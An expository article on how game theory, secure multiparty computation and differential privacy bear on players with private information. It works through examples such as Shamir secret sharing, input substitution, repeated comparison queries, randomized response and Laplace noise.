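# Differential Privacy and Secure Computation in Games: What Players Can Learn, and What a Protocol Can Promise

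## Games in which players hold secrets

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, called players, affect one another's outcomes. A number called the payoff measures how much a player likes each outcome. In many of these situations, players hold secrets. For example, a bidder knows what a house is worth to her but the seller does not, and a patient knows a diagnosis that an insurer would pay to learn. Computer scientists have developed two kinds of protection for such secrets. Secure multiparty computation, or secure computation for short, lets people compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can alter a result. Game theory, rather than either of these tools, is used to predict how people with secrets will behave.

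Suppose Bea works for Abe and may be looking for another job. Abe has a promotion to give, and Bea wants it whether or not she is looking. If Abe knew she was looking, he would give it to someone else. He asks her whether she is. She can say yes, say no or decline to answer, and Abe will draw conclusions from whichever she does.

### Types and beliefs

Bea's secret is her type, the term for whatever a player knows privately that bears on the game. The term comes from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, which used it to avoid an infinite regress. Abe's decision depends on what he thinks Bea is, Bea's reply depends on what she thinks Abe thinks, Abe's reading of the reply depends on what he thinks she thinks he thinks, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this regress with a single lottery held before play begins. Chance draws every player's type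 from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only their own. His example was a pair of rival firms, each sure of its own costs and finances but unsure of the other's. Harsanyi's types can also include a player's beliefs about everyone else, but Bea's type has only two values, yes (she is looking) and no.

The strong assumption here is that all players start from the same distribution. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs cannot all be derived from one shared distribution, but theorists usually assume that they can.

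Suppose 30 in every 100 employees in Bea's position are looking for another job. Then Abe's prior, the probability he assigns to Bea being one of them before he sees any evidence, is 0.3. His posterior is the probability he assigns afterwards. To compute it by Bayes' rule, he multiplies the prior for each type (looking or not looking) by the probability that this type would produce the evidence, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

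A refusal to answer makes a good example. Say that half of the employees who are looking decline to answer, and that one in ten of the others also decline, on principle. When Bea declines, Abe's posterior is

P(yes | refusal) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

Abe's estimate has more than doubled, even though Bea has said nothing. How much her silence reveals depends on how often employees who are not looking also refuse. If half of them did, Abe's estimate would return to 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3.

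### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan with an action for each type the player might have. Bea knows her own type, but her strategy must also cover the other one, because Abe doesn't know which type she is and can interpret a "no" only by asking what each type would have said. A pure strategy picks one action for each type, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the actions, so that a Bea who is looking might deny it two times in three.

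A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no type of any player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another plan while the others keep to theirs. (A Nash equilibrium is the same thing in a game without private types.)

For example, suppose Abe gets 1 when his decision fits the truth and 0 otherwise, so he passes Bea over whenever he thinks she is more likely than not to be looking. Bea loses 2 if he passes her over and 1 if she lies, because of her conscience or the risk of discovery. We ignore refusals.

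With a prior of 0.3 that an employee is looking for another job, everyone saying no is an equilibrium. If Bea is looking, she loses 1 by lying, but admitting the truth would lose her the promotion, which is worth 2 to her. If she is not looking, she tells the truth and loses nothing. Because Abe hears the same answer from everyone, his estimate stays at 0.3 and he promotes her. If the penalty for lying rises to 3, employees who are looking do better by admitting it, and Abe learns the type of everyone he asks.

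When the cost of a lie is back at 1 and the prior is 0.6, both players mix in equilibrium. If everyone said no, Abe's belief would stay at 0.6 and he would pass them all over, so a Bea who was looking would do better to admit it and avoid the loss from lying. If everyone told the truth, Abe would believe every "no", and a Bea who was looking would gain by lying. Instead, employees who are looking lie two times in three, and Abe passes over half of those who say no. Of 100 employees, 60 are looking, and 40 of these say no, along with the 40 who say it truthfully. Abe's posterior after a "no" is therefore exactly one half, which makes him indifferent between passing an employee over and not. A liar loses 1 for the lie and on average another 1 from the chance of being passed over. She would also lose 2 by confessing, so she is willing to mix. An employee who is not looking loses 1 on average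 despite telling the truth, because Abe cannot tell her honest "no" from a false one.

### Actions that give the type away

Bea's problem is a signalling game. One player, the sender, knows her type and sends a message or takes some visible action. The other, the receiver, sees it and responds. The classic case is Spence's model of education, the main illustration in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007). Employers can see a worker's degree but not her ability. Able workers find degrees easier to earn, so they study to set themselves apart, and employers pay graduates more.

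Sobel calls an equilibrium separating when each type sends different signals, so that the receiver can infer the type completely, as in Bea's game when the penalty for lying is 3. He calls it pooling when all types send the same signal, so that the receiver learns nothing, as in the game where everybody says no. The mixed equilibrium lies between the two: a "yes" tells Abe Bea's type for certain, while a "no" lowers his estimate from 0.6 to 0.5. Some writers use "pooling" more loosely, for any equilibrium in which the types' signals overlap enough to prevent certainty, but such an equilibrium can still leak a good deal, as the drop from 0.6 to 0.5 shows.

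Signalling games often have several equilibria, which matters when someone uses a rule to predict behaviour. In the earlier example, where the prior is 0.3 and lying lowers the payoff by 1, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to say yes, if Abe would take a "no" as proof that the speaker was looking. Employees who are not looking then lie and lose 1 to avoid losing 2. Bayes' rule does not exclude Abe's strange belief, because nobody ever says no and there is no evidence to apply the rule to. Theorists add further conditions to exclude such equilibria. One that Sobel lists, the intuitive criterion, bars the receiver from attributing an unexpected message to a type that could never gain by sending it. A Bea who is looking already gets the promotion here without lying, so saying no could only hurt her. Abe must then attribute a "no" to the other type, so employees who are not looking no longer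 need to lie, and the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which everyone says no survives the same test.

Most of the signalling literature asks when a sender manages to reveal her type, whereas here the question is when she manages to hide it. In *Privacy Games*, Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014) study a game much like Bea's, in which A offers B a choice of two coupons and then tries to profit from what the choice reveals. For example, a car insurer might offer customers a choice between an eyewear coupon and a ticket to a car race, then raise the premium of those who turn out to have poor eyesight or a taste for speed. *Privacy Games* shows that quite small changes in what A earns from a good guess move B from a randomized choice to a wholly predictable one.

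### Two reasons to keep a secret

So far, Bea has minded what Abe will do. She might also simply dislike his knowing. Lin (2022) calls the first an instrumental preference for privacy and the second an intrinsic one, and *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (2024) adopts these terms. The intrinsic loss occurs when somebody collects the information, whatever happens next. The instrumental loss is the expected harm from how others will use the information, minus any expected benefit, so it can be a gain. If Bea is not looking, for example, she would be glad for Abe to know that. Lin found that the intrinsic part varies widely between people and between kinds of data.

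Instrumental and intrinsic reasons for hiding call for different remedies. If Abe could bind himself to ignore the answer, Bea would lose her instrumental reason for hiding it but keep her intrinsic one. Pai and Roth make a similar point about health records in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013). Making a person's medical history public presumably hurts more where insurers and employers may discriminate on it, so an analyst who treats the dislike of exposure as a fixed number in the payoffs will misjudge the effect of a change in the law. They add that a ban on using one attribute may fail because other information can stand in for it.

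The instrumental value of privacy can even be negative. Pai and Roth describe a model in which a seller remembers past customers and charges them more, and customers can buy anonymity. If anonymity is free, all the customers choose it, which leaves them worse off and the seller better off. Chen and colleagues, discussing the same line of work, explain that this happens because a buyer who knows the seller keeps records can turn down an early offer to get a lower price later.

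In practice the two motives are hard to separate. *Perception Games and Privacy* (Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2014) describes Alice, who holds left-wing or right-wing views and reads one of two political blogs while someone may be watching. Reading the blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her, and full exposure of those views lowers her payoff by 1. Unlike Bea, she wants to hide whichever type she is. Her game has three equilibria. In the first, she reads the blog she prefers and reveals her views, for a total payoff of 0. She gains nothing by switching, because a watcher who assumes that readers share their blog's views would become equally sure that she held the opposite views, and she would lose the reading she enjoys. In the other two equilibria, both types read the same blog. If both read the left-wing blog, a left-wing Alice gets 1 and a right-wing Alice gets 0. The right-wing Alice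 gains nothing by switching, because the 1 she would get from reading her preferred blog would be offset by the exposure of her views.

Gradwohl and Smorodinsky suggest, as one explanation for Alice's dislike of exposure, that she fears a future boss whose politics she cannot guess. Her loss of 1 from exposure then stands in for a harm that nobody can yet specify. Much of the desire for privacy that looks intrinsic, as Alice's does, may also come from fear of such harms.

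### Mediators and correlated equilibrium

Secrecy can also benefit everyone in a game. The standard example uses a mediator, a trusted party who collects any reports the players make and privately recommends an action to each. Players may ignore the advice. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over sets of recommendations in which every player wants to follow their own recommendation if the others follow theirs. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the idea to a 1974 article by Robert Aumann.

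Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, use the game of chicken to show how a mediator can help. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, they get 4 each. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, both get 0. Without a mediator, the only symmetric equilibrium has each driver toss a coin, which gives them 2.5 each on average. A mediator can do better by picking with equal chances among three outcomes (both swerve, only the first swerves, only the second swerves) and telling each driver only his own move. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so he drives on and gets 5. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Both moves are then worth 2.5 to him on average, so he has no reason to disobey. The average payoff rises to 3⅓ each.

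The scheme depends on keeping each driver's advice private. If the mediator announced that both should swerve, each driver would see that they could get 5 instead of 4 by driving on. Dodis and Rabin write that privacy is the goal in cryptography but a means in game theory. Forges and Ray report that a large majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though experimenters have struggled to establish why.

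When players have types, they first report them to the mediator. Bea would tell the mediator whether she was looking, and Abe would hear only "promote her" or "do not promote her". Bea could spoil the arrangement by lying, and Abe could spoil it by ignoring the advice.

### Three questions

Suppose Abe gives up on individual confessions and asks his staff only for a total, the number of them who are looking.

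A player can learn more from the process than from the result alone. If staff write their answers on slips of paper and a colleague counts them, that colleague learns everybody's answer. A trustworthy mediator would keep the slips to herself. Secure computation aims to give the same protection without needing such a person.

The total itself can reveal players' secrets, however carefully it was counted. On a team of two, Bea's colleague can subtract his own answer from the total to get hers. On a team of any size, Abe learns everyone's type if the total is zero or equals the headcount. Only changing what Abe sees can help, and differential privacy does this by making the published figure partly random.

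Dodis and Rabin note that cryptographers divide the parties to a protocol into honest ones, who follow instructions without needing a motive, and malicious ones, who may do anything. Game theorists instead assume that every player acts in their own interest. Bea fits neither of the cryptographers' categories. She can enter a false "no" in even the most carefully built count, and whether she does depends on what she would lose by lying, what Abe will do with the total, and how much of it he could trace to her.

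## What secure computation hides and what it leaves exposed

In cryptography, the trustworthy mediator who would count the staff's slips is called the trusted party. The imaginary arrangement in which she does so is the ideal model, and the calculation she performs is the ideal function. In a real protocol, the staff have no mediator and send one another messages instead. The protocol is secure if nobody can do more harm by attacking it than they could in the ideal model.

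### The ideal model and the simulator

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) describes the ideal model for two parties, one honest and the other controlled by an attacker (the adversary). The honest party sends its true input to a trusted party. The adversary can send the true input of the party it controls, send a different one, or quit. The trusted party computes the function and gives the adversary its output first. The adversary then decides whether the honest party also receives an output or only a notice that the other side has quit.

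To prove a real protocol secure, the cryptographer builds a simulator. This algorithm works in the ideal model, where it sees only the adversary's inputs and outputs, and must invent the messages the adversary would have received in the real protocol. If the adversary cannot tell the invented messages from real ones, the real ones revealed nothing beyond the output. If the adversary may break the rules, the simulator must also work out which input the adversary was in effect using and make the invented messages fit the output that this input produces.

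The honest parties' outputs must also match those of the ideal model, so the adversary cannot corrupt the result. The adversary also cannot base its own input on someone else's. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, point out that with some encryption schemes a bidder could turn an encrypted $100 bid into an encrypted $101 bid without learning the first amount. The trusted party in the ideal model shows nobody the bids, so a secure protocol must prevent this.

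The strength of the guarantee depends on what "cannot tell" means. Dodis and Rabin call security perfect if the real and invented messages have identical probabilities, statistical if the probabilities differ very slightly, and computational if they may differ a good deal but no feasible amount of computing would expose the difference.

### Adding up without showing the numbers

Suppose the team is Bea, Carl and Dana. Bea and Dana are looking for another job, so each holds a 1, and Carl holds a 0. They want to learn the total, 2, and nothing else. Assume for now that all three are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the instructions but study whatever they receive. Dodis and Rabin describe a common three-stage design in which the players split their inputs into shares and distribute them, compute on the shares, and then reconstruct the output.

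In the first stage the players use Shamir secret sharing. All the arithmetic is modulo 7, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. Bea picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line 1 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is her secret. She keeps the value at x = 1, sends Carl the value at x = 2 and Dana the value at x = 3. Carl and Dana do the same with their own secrets, picking random slopes of, say, 5 and 2.

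| Line | Bea holds (x = 1) | Carl holds (x = 2) | Dana holds (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea's: 1 + 3x | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Carl's: 0 + 5x | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Dana's: 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Suppose Carl receives a 0 from Bea. If her secret is 1, her slope must be 3, and if her secret is 0, her slope must be 0. She was equally likely to pick either slope, so the share doesn't change his estimate of her secret. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret.

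In the second stage, each player adds up the three shares in their column, which requires no messages. The sum of several lines is another line, here 2 + 3x, and its value at x = 0 is the total. In the third stage, the players announce their sums, 5, 1 and 4. Any two of these are enough to find the total. For example, the slope from 5 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2 is −4, which is 3 modulo 7, so the value at x = 0 is 5 − 3 = 2.

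It is easy to build a simulator for Carl here. Given his input, his slope and the total of 2, it has to invent the four numbers he sees: two shares from his colleagues and the two sums they announce. It picks the shares at random, say 0 and 5. Adding the 3 that Carl kept from his own line makes his sum 8, or 1 modulo 7. Only one line modulo 7 has the value 2 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and it gives 5 and 4 as the other two sums. In the real protocol the shares are just as random, and the total fixes the announcements in the same way. The invented numbers therefore have exactly the same probabilities as the real ones, so Carl learns nothing from the protocol beyond the total.

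Multiplication takes more work. If the players want the product of Bea's and Dana's secrets, each can multiply the two shares they hold, which gives 5, 0 and 0. These lie on the curve (1 + 3x)(1 + 2x), whose value at x = 0 is the product, 1. But the curve is quadratic, so determining it takes three points instead of two, and the players must exchange more messages to get shares that lie on a line again. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any function that a computer can evaluate.

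### How large a coalition a protocol can withstand

If Carl and Dana form a coalition and pool the 0 and the 3 they got from Bea, they recover her line and her secret. Larger groups of players can guard against this by using curves of higher degree. With degree k, any k players together learn nothing about the secret, and any k + 1 recover it. The product of two such curves has degree 2k, and 2k + 1 points are needed to determine it, so this method of multiplying works only if k is less than half the number of players, n.

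Coalitions that break the rules are harder to protect against, and protocols can offer three levels of guarantee. With guaranteed output delivery, a coalition cannot stop the honest players from getting the result. With fairness, it can halt the computation, but then its own members get no result either. With only correctness and privacy, it can get its own result and deny the others theirs, but any result an honest player does receive is correct, and the inputs stay hidden. Dodis and Rabin collect the main results for coalitions of malicious players.

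| Coalition size | Out of ten players | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than n/3 | 3 | Output delivery | Private channels between players |
| Less than n/2 | 4 | Output delivery, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels and a broadcast channel |
| Less than n/2 | 4 | Output delivery | The same channels, an adversary with limited computing power, and a cryptographic assumption |
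| Up to n − 1 | 9 | Correctness and privacy only | As in the row above |

In the first two rows the adversary may have unlimited computing power. A broadcast channel carries a message to all players at once, so a cheat cannot tell them different things. The cryptographic assumption holds if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard. Physical props can improve on these figures. With envelopes that stay sealed until a set time, a protocol can be fair against n − 1 colluders, and with a ballot box that shuffles the envelopes it can also guarantee delivery.

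Lindell and Pinkas explain that without an honest majority, no general method can guarantee output delivery or fairness, so the ideal model for that case lets the adversary quit after seeing its output. Two-player protocols always fall into this category, because one cheater is half of the players. For example, suppose two players toss a coin by message. The first sends a sealed random bit, the second replies with an unsealed random bit, and the first then unseals theirs. The toss is heads if the bits differ. The first player knows the result before unsealing and can quit if it is unfavorable. Whether quitting is worthwhile depends on the payoffs.

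### What the output gives away

Carl and Dana could have subtracted their own entries from the total instead of pooling their shares. In any sum of n inputs, n − 1 colluders can recover the last one, and no protocol can prevent this, because they could do the same in the ideal model. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) uses the term "minimum unavoidable leakage" for what an adversary can infer from the output and the inputs of the players it controls.

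Some leaks are less obvious. Lindell and Pinkas describe two parties who hold equally large sets of numbers and securely compute the median of all the numbers. If the median is smaller than every number in the first set, both parties learn that every number in the second set is smaller than every number in the first.

Researchers measure such leaks in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A secret has 1 bit if it is equally likely to be either of 2 values, 2 bits if there are 4 values, and 3 bits if there are 8. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction and quantum summation and their relation* (2026) calculates the leak from sums of whole numbers between 0 and 99, each of which starts with about 6.6 bits. An outsider who sees the sum of two such numbers learns an average of 0.721 bits about either one. The leak falls to 0.163 bits with five numbers, 0.076 with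 ten, and 0.015 with fifty.

An insider can infer more than an outsider, because they can subtract their own entry first. In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) studied what an average salary reveals, prompted by Boston surveys of the gender pay gap that used secure computation. They proved that what an attacker learns from a sum depends on how many people contribute besides the target, the attacker and any accomplices, and not on the attacker's own entry. With typical salary data, the target's entropy loss stays below 5% with five such people and falls to 1% with 24. The designers of the Boston study had recommended at least five contributors in total, without measuring how much information the result would reveal.

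These are averages over all possible results, so they can hide bad cases. If each employee is looking for another job with probability 0.3, a team of five has a total of zero about 17% of the time, which reveals that nobody is looking. In a team of ten, this still happens nearly 3% of the time. Differential privacy addresses those cases by adding random noise. As Meisingseth and Rechberger explain in *SoK*, differential privacy concerns what can be computed privately, while secure computation concerns how to compute it.

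### Entering something false

A false "no" from Bea is input substitution, which the ideal model permits, so a secure protocol cannot prevent it. Dodis and Rabin treat the value that the simulator passes on for a dishonest player as that player's effective input, and the output is correct relative to that value. Refusing to enter anything also counts as an input, and the function has to specify what happens then.

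A player can use input substitution to spy. Suppose Abe and Bea are considering a deal in which she moves to another office. Each enters 1 if they want the deal and 0 if they don't, and a secure protocol computes the AND of the two inputs, which is 1 only if both entered 1. A player who enters 0 always gets 0 and learns nothing about the other's input, while a player who enters 1 learns the other's input. If both are honest, nobody who turns the deal down finds out whether the other wanted it. But if Bea doesn't want to move, she can still enter 1 to find out whether Abe wants her to go.

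Bea may be deterred from entering a false 1 if it commits her to the deal. Suppose that finding out Abe's answer is worth 1 to her, that having to move would lower her payoff by 10, and that Abe wants the deal with probability 0.5. If a 1 commits her, her expected loss from having to move is 5, so she does better with an honest 0. If she can back out freely, she enters 1. Commitment deters her less when Abe is unlikely to agree. If he wants the deal with probability 0.05, her expected loss falls to 0.5, and she will still enter 1.

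Another remedy is for the protocol to check the inputs and accept only those with a valid digital signature, such as salaries that the payroll office has signed. This doesn't work for Bea's preferences, because nobody else can vouch for them.

In *Non-cooperative computation* (2005), Shoham and Tennenholtz asked which functions self-interested players would compute honestly. Each player holds one bit and reports it, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre that announces the result. Each player's first priority is to know the right answer, and their second is for the others to get it wrong. They proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium for a yes/no function exactly when two conditions hold. No player whose input can affect the result may have an input that settles it alone, and no player may be able to reverse the result in every case by switching their input. Majority voting among three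 players meets both conditions. AND fails the first because a player with a 0 already knows that the result is 0. That player can enter 1 and still know the right answer, while misleading the other player if the other has entered a 1.

The centre can make AND work for these players by paying a small subsidy to anyone who reports a 0, which gives a player who holds a 0 a reason to report it. The payment must be too small to tempt a player who holds a 1. That player could collect it by reporting a 0, but would then have to guess the other player's input. If a player loses 1 for a wrong answer and the other player holds a 1 with probability 0.3, any payment below 0.3 is small enough.

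Bea's motive, however, is curiosity. In *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two wishes to the model: discovering the other players' inputs and hiding one's own. They consider every possible ranking of the players' wishes. If players put curiosity first and the right answer second, honest reporting also requires that a player's two possible inputs reveal equally much, on average, about the others' inputs. With AND, entering 1 always reveals the other player's input and entering 0 never does. Majority voting among three players has a similar problem. A player who enters 0 learns both of the other votes if both are 1, and a player who enters 1 learns them if both are 0, so the two inputs are equally revealing only if 0 and 1 are equally common. If players would rather keep others ignorant than learn the answer themselves, they won't report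 honestly for any function.

A strict ranking rules out trade-offs like Bea's, in which a large enough cost outweighs her curiosity. A subsidy would stop her from snooping only if it were worth more to her than Abe's answer, so an arbitrarily small one would not be enough.

### Choosing the most revealing input

According to Baccarini and colleagues, Ah-Fat and Huth made the first in-depth study of leakage from outputs. The attacker in that study follows the protocol exactly but chooses an input to learn as much as possible. This gains the attacker nothing when the function is a sum, but other functions are more vulnerable. If three players compute ab + c, the player who holds a can enter 0 and learn c.

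A player can sometimes learn more about another player's input by lying slightly about their own. In one of Ah-Fat and Huth's examples, three players hold whole numbers x, y and z from 1 to 30 and compute 3xy − 2yz, and the first wants to know y. If x is odd, the result is odd exactly when y is odd, which rules out half of the possible values of y. An even x gives no such clue. A first player whose true number is 14 can therefore enter 15 and learn much more about y while barely changing the result. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018), which generalises the measure, gives an example in which an attacker who enters 2 learns little about the other player's number and one who enters 15 learns it exactly. It proposes approximate outputs as a defence.

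Ah-Fat and Huth also turn the choice of inputs into a game. The attacker holds x, the target holds y, and a bystander holds z, all between 1 and 4. Together they compute 2xy − xz − yz. The target's payoff is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about y after the result is revealed, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that. In equilibrium the attacker enters 3 and the target enters 1. The attacker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about y and is left with half a bit on average.

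This game is more useful for ranking inputs by how much they would reveal or expose than for predicting behaviour. The calculation assumes that the attacker considers all four values of y equally likely, but an attacker who had worked out the equilibrium would already know that the target would enter 1. The game also assumes that neither player cares whether the result is right, and the attacker learns only the number the target entered, which may not be the true one.

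### Asking again

A function that reveals little in one run can reveal a player's whole input if the players compute it repeatedly. Suppose the lowest weekly salary Bea would accept in a new job is $700, and Abe knows only that it is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. Each run of a secure protocol reveals to him only whether her figure is at least as high as the number he enters. He enters 512 and gets a yes, then 768 and gets a no. He continues with 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701, halving the range each time, and after the tenth answer only 700 is left.

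All ten computations were secure. Lindell presents a theorem that secure protocols run one after another are as safe as a series of calls to a trusted party. But the trusted party in the theorem keeps no memory from one call to the next, and Abe could have found Bea's figure just as quickly by asking it ten times.

Bea's protection has to come from limits on Abe's questions. If he gets only three comparisons, 128 possible figures remain. If he gets ten but must choose all his numbers in advance, they divide the range into eleven stretches of about 93 figures each. Making his offers binding also helps. If Abe had to hire Bea at the first number he entered that met her minimum, his search would end at the second step, and he would be paying her $768 a week, knowing only that her minimum was between $512 and $767.

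Repeated totals carry the same danger. If Abe learns the team's total and then the total without Bea, he can subtract to get her answer. The risk is smaller when more of the team changes between the two counts. Baccarini and colleagues examined a target who takes part in two computations with the same input, and found that replacing half of the participants in between protects the target best. The target then loses only about 30% as much entropy in the second computation as in the first.

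Bea could also decide when to stop answering. But Abe would see when she stopped, and if she refused only when his numbers came close to hers, he would learn from a refusal that they were close.

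## What differential privacy bounds, and how it differs from secure computation

Abe still learned Bea's minimum salary from ten secure computations, because the answers themselves revealed it. Differential privacy makes such answers partly random, and its parameter ε measures how much protection the randomness gives.

### The definition

Take any rule that turns people's data into an output, such as a total or a yes/no answer. The rule may use random numbers. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in only one person's data. The rule is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

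P(output in S | data x) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | data x′).

If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the output, so the output is useless. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most about 10%, and if ε is 1.1, by at most a factor of about 3. The definition comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a 2006 paper whose journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017).

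An exact total fails the test for every ε, because the total is always 0 if nobody on the team is looking for another job and never 0 if only Bea is. Any rule without randomness also fails, unless it always gives the same output. If two datasets give different outputs, we can turn one into the other by changing one person's data at a time. The output must change at some step, and there one person's data determine it.

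A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows for rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. It protects people only if δ is tiny. Suppose a rule picks one of ten employees at random and publishes that person's name and answer. Changing Bea's answer matters only when the rule picks her, so the rule passes with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, even though it always exposes somebody. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses this rule to show why the definition needs a limit on ratios as well as on differences. It finds the looser version meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people and an ε of 0.1, that threshold is one in a million.

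### Randomized response

The simplest differentially private rule is randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965 to encourage people to answer surveys truthfully. Abe asks Bea whether she is looking, and she tosses a coin where he can't see it. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. If it lands heads, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Each answer is three times as likely from an employee for whom it is true as from one for whom it is false, so the largest ratio is 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

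This ratio limits how far Abe's beliefs can move. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that Bea is looking divided by the probability that she is not. By Bayes' rule, Abe's new odds are his prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is either 3 or 1/3.

| Prior | Posterior after "yes" | Posterior after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.125 |
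| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

For example, a prior of 0.1 means odds of 1/9. A "yes" triples them to 1/3, a probability of 0.25. By comparison, a refusal that was five times as likely from employees who were looking raised Abe's estimate from 0.3 to 0.68.

Even a limited change in Abe's beliefs can lose Bea the promotion. Abe passes over anyone he thinks more likely than not to be looking, and his estimate after a "yes" is 0.56. If she follows the coins, she loses the promotion with probability 3/4 when she is looking and 1/4 when she is not. A "yes" would leave his estimate at one half or below only if she told the truth with probability at most 0.7. He would then promote her whatever she said, so her answer would not help him decide. The value of ε also assumes that she follows the coins, but the definition gives her no reason to. If a "yes" loses her the promotion, she has a reason to say no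 whatever the coins show.

Abe can still estimate how many employees are looking from their randomized answers. If 30 of 100 employees are looking, about 40 will say yes: three quarters of the 30 and one quarter of the other 70. Abe doubles the share of yeses and subtracts one half, which gives 2 × 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.30. The estimate is unreliable because the coin flips give it a standard deviation of 8.7 people.

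If the staff trust a curator to hold their true answers, the curator can add noise once, to the exact total. The standard choice is Laplace noise, whose probability curve peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit on either side. One person can change the total by at most 1, so their answer shifts the curve by at most one unit and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 and exceeds 3 in size with probability 1/27. This standard deviation stays the same when the number of employees rises from 100 to 10,000, whereas with randomized response it grows from 8.7 to 87.

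Noise also limits what a colleague can learn by subtraction. A colleague who knows everyone else's answers can subtract them from the noisy total, but the result is Bea's answer plus the noise, which can multiply the colleague's odds on her answer by at most 3. All of this assumes that the curator really added the noise, which nobody can tell from a single output.

### Reuse, repetition and groups

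Unless Abe goes back to the data, he can round the output, feed it into a forecast or compare it with other records, and the result will depend on Bea's data no more than the output did. Theorists call this property post-processing. Removing names from records doesn't guarantee the same protection. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall that somebody identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" data with the voter register.

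When a rule produces several outputs, their ε values add up. If Bea tosses new coins each time Abe asks and says "yes" twice, the odds are multiplied by 9 and his estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.79. A third "yes" takes it to 0.92. She can avoid this by tossing the coins once and repeating the same answer.

For a series of different questions about the same secret, she needs a limit on the total ε. Suppose she answers each of Abe's ten salary comparisons truthfully with probability 3/4. The limit on the ratio is then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is no protection when there are only 1,024 possible salaries. To keep the total at ln 3, she would have to tell the truth with probability only 0.527 each time. If Abe began by thinking all the salaries equally likely, he could then never give any one a probability above 0.3%. He would also learn very little from asking. Dwork and Roth describe this trade-off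 more generally, saying that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the technique.

Refusing dangerous questions is a poor substitute for adding noise. Abe can learn from a refusal, and Dwork and Roth point out that if the questions can be complicated enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two of them together expose someone. With noise, nobody has to spot such pairs. If Abe gets a noisy total for the whole team and then another without Bea, only the first depends on her answer, so her ε is still ln 3. Her colleagues are in both totals, so their ε doubles to ln 9.

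The guarantee weakens when several people's data change together. For a group of k people, the limit on the ratio is e^(kε). Suppose Abe knows that Bea and two friends plan to start a firm together, so either all three are looking or none is. The total then differs by 3 between the two cases, and a noisy total with ε = ln 3 can multiply Abe's odds that Bea is looking by 27, raising his estimate from 0.3 to 0.92. The same limit applies to a coalition whose members agree to enter false answers, so three colluders can make an outcome up to 27 times as likely. Colluders who only pool what they know about others do not raise the limit for a noisy total, because the definition already allows for an observer who knows everyone's data except Bea's.

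The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Software that protects each film rating separately can hide whether Bea watched a particular western but still reveal that she loves westerns.

### What an observer can still learn

Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding also helped her, because it led her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy does not prevent such effects, and preventing them would require hiding the link between smoking and cancer.

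A stricter standard would require that a release leave Abe's beliefs about Bea unchanged. Cryptographers hold encryption to this standard, so someone who intercepts an encrypted message should be no better at guessing its contents than someone who has not seen it. Dwork explains that the standard doesn't carry over to data analysis. In encryption, the receiver should learn the message and the eavesdropper should not, but a data analyst may be both receiver and eavesdropper.

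The proof that no useful release can meet the stricter standard relies on side information. Suppose a staff survey will show whether salary expectations have risen or fallen, and Abe thinks the two equally likely. Someone who knows the result and Bea's secret truthfully tells him that she is looking if expectations have risen and not looking if they have fallen. This tip alone tells him nothing about her, so his estimate remains 0.3. Once the survey comes out, he knows her type, even if she never took part. Noise that hides one person's answer does not prevent this, because the survey is useful only if it still shows the overall trend. In the general proof, the unpredictable result is the key to an encrypted secret. Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit the impossibility to Dwork and Naor, and cite related work by Kifer and Machanavajjhala.

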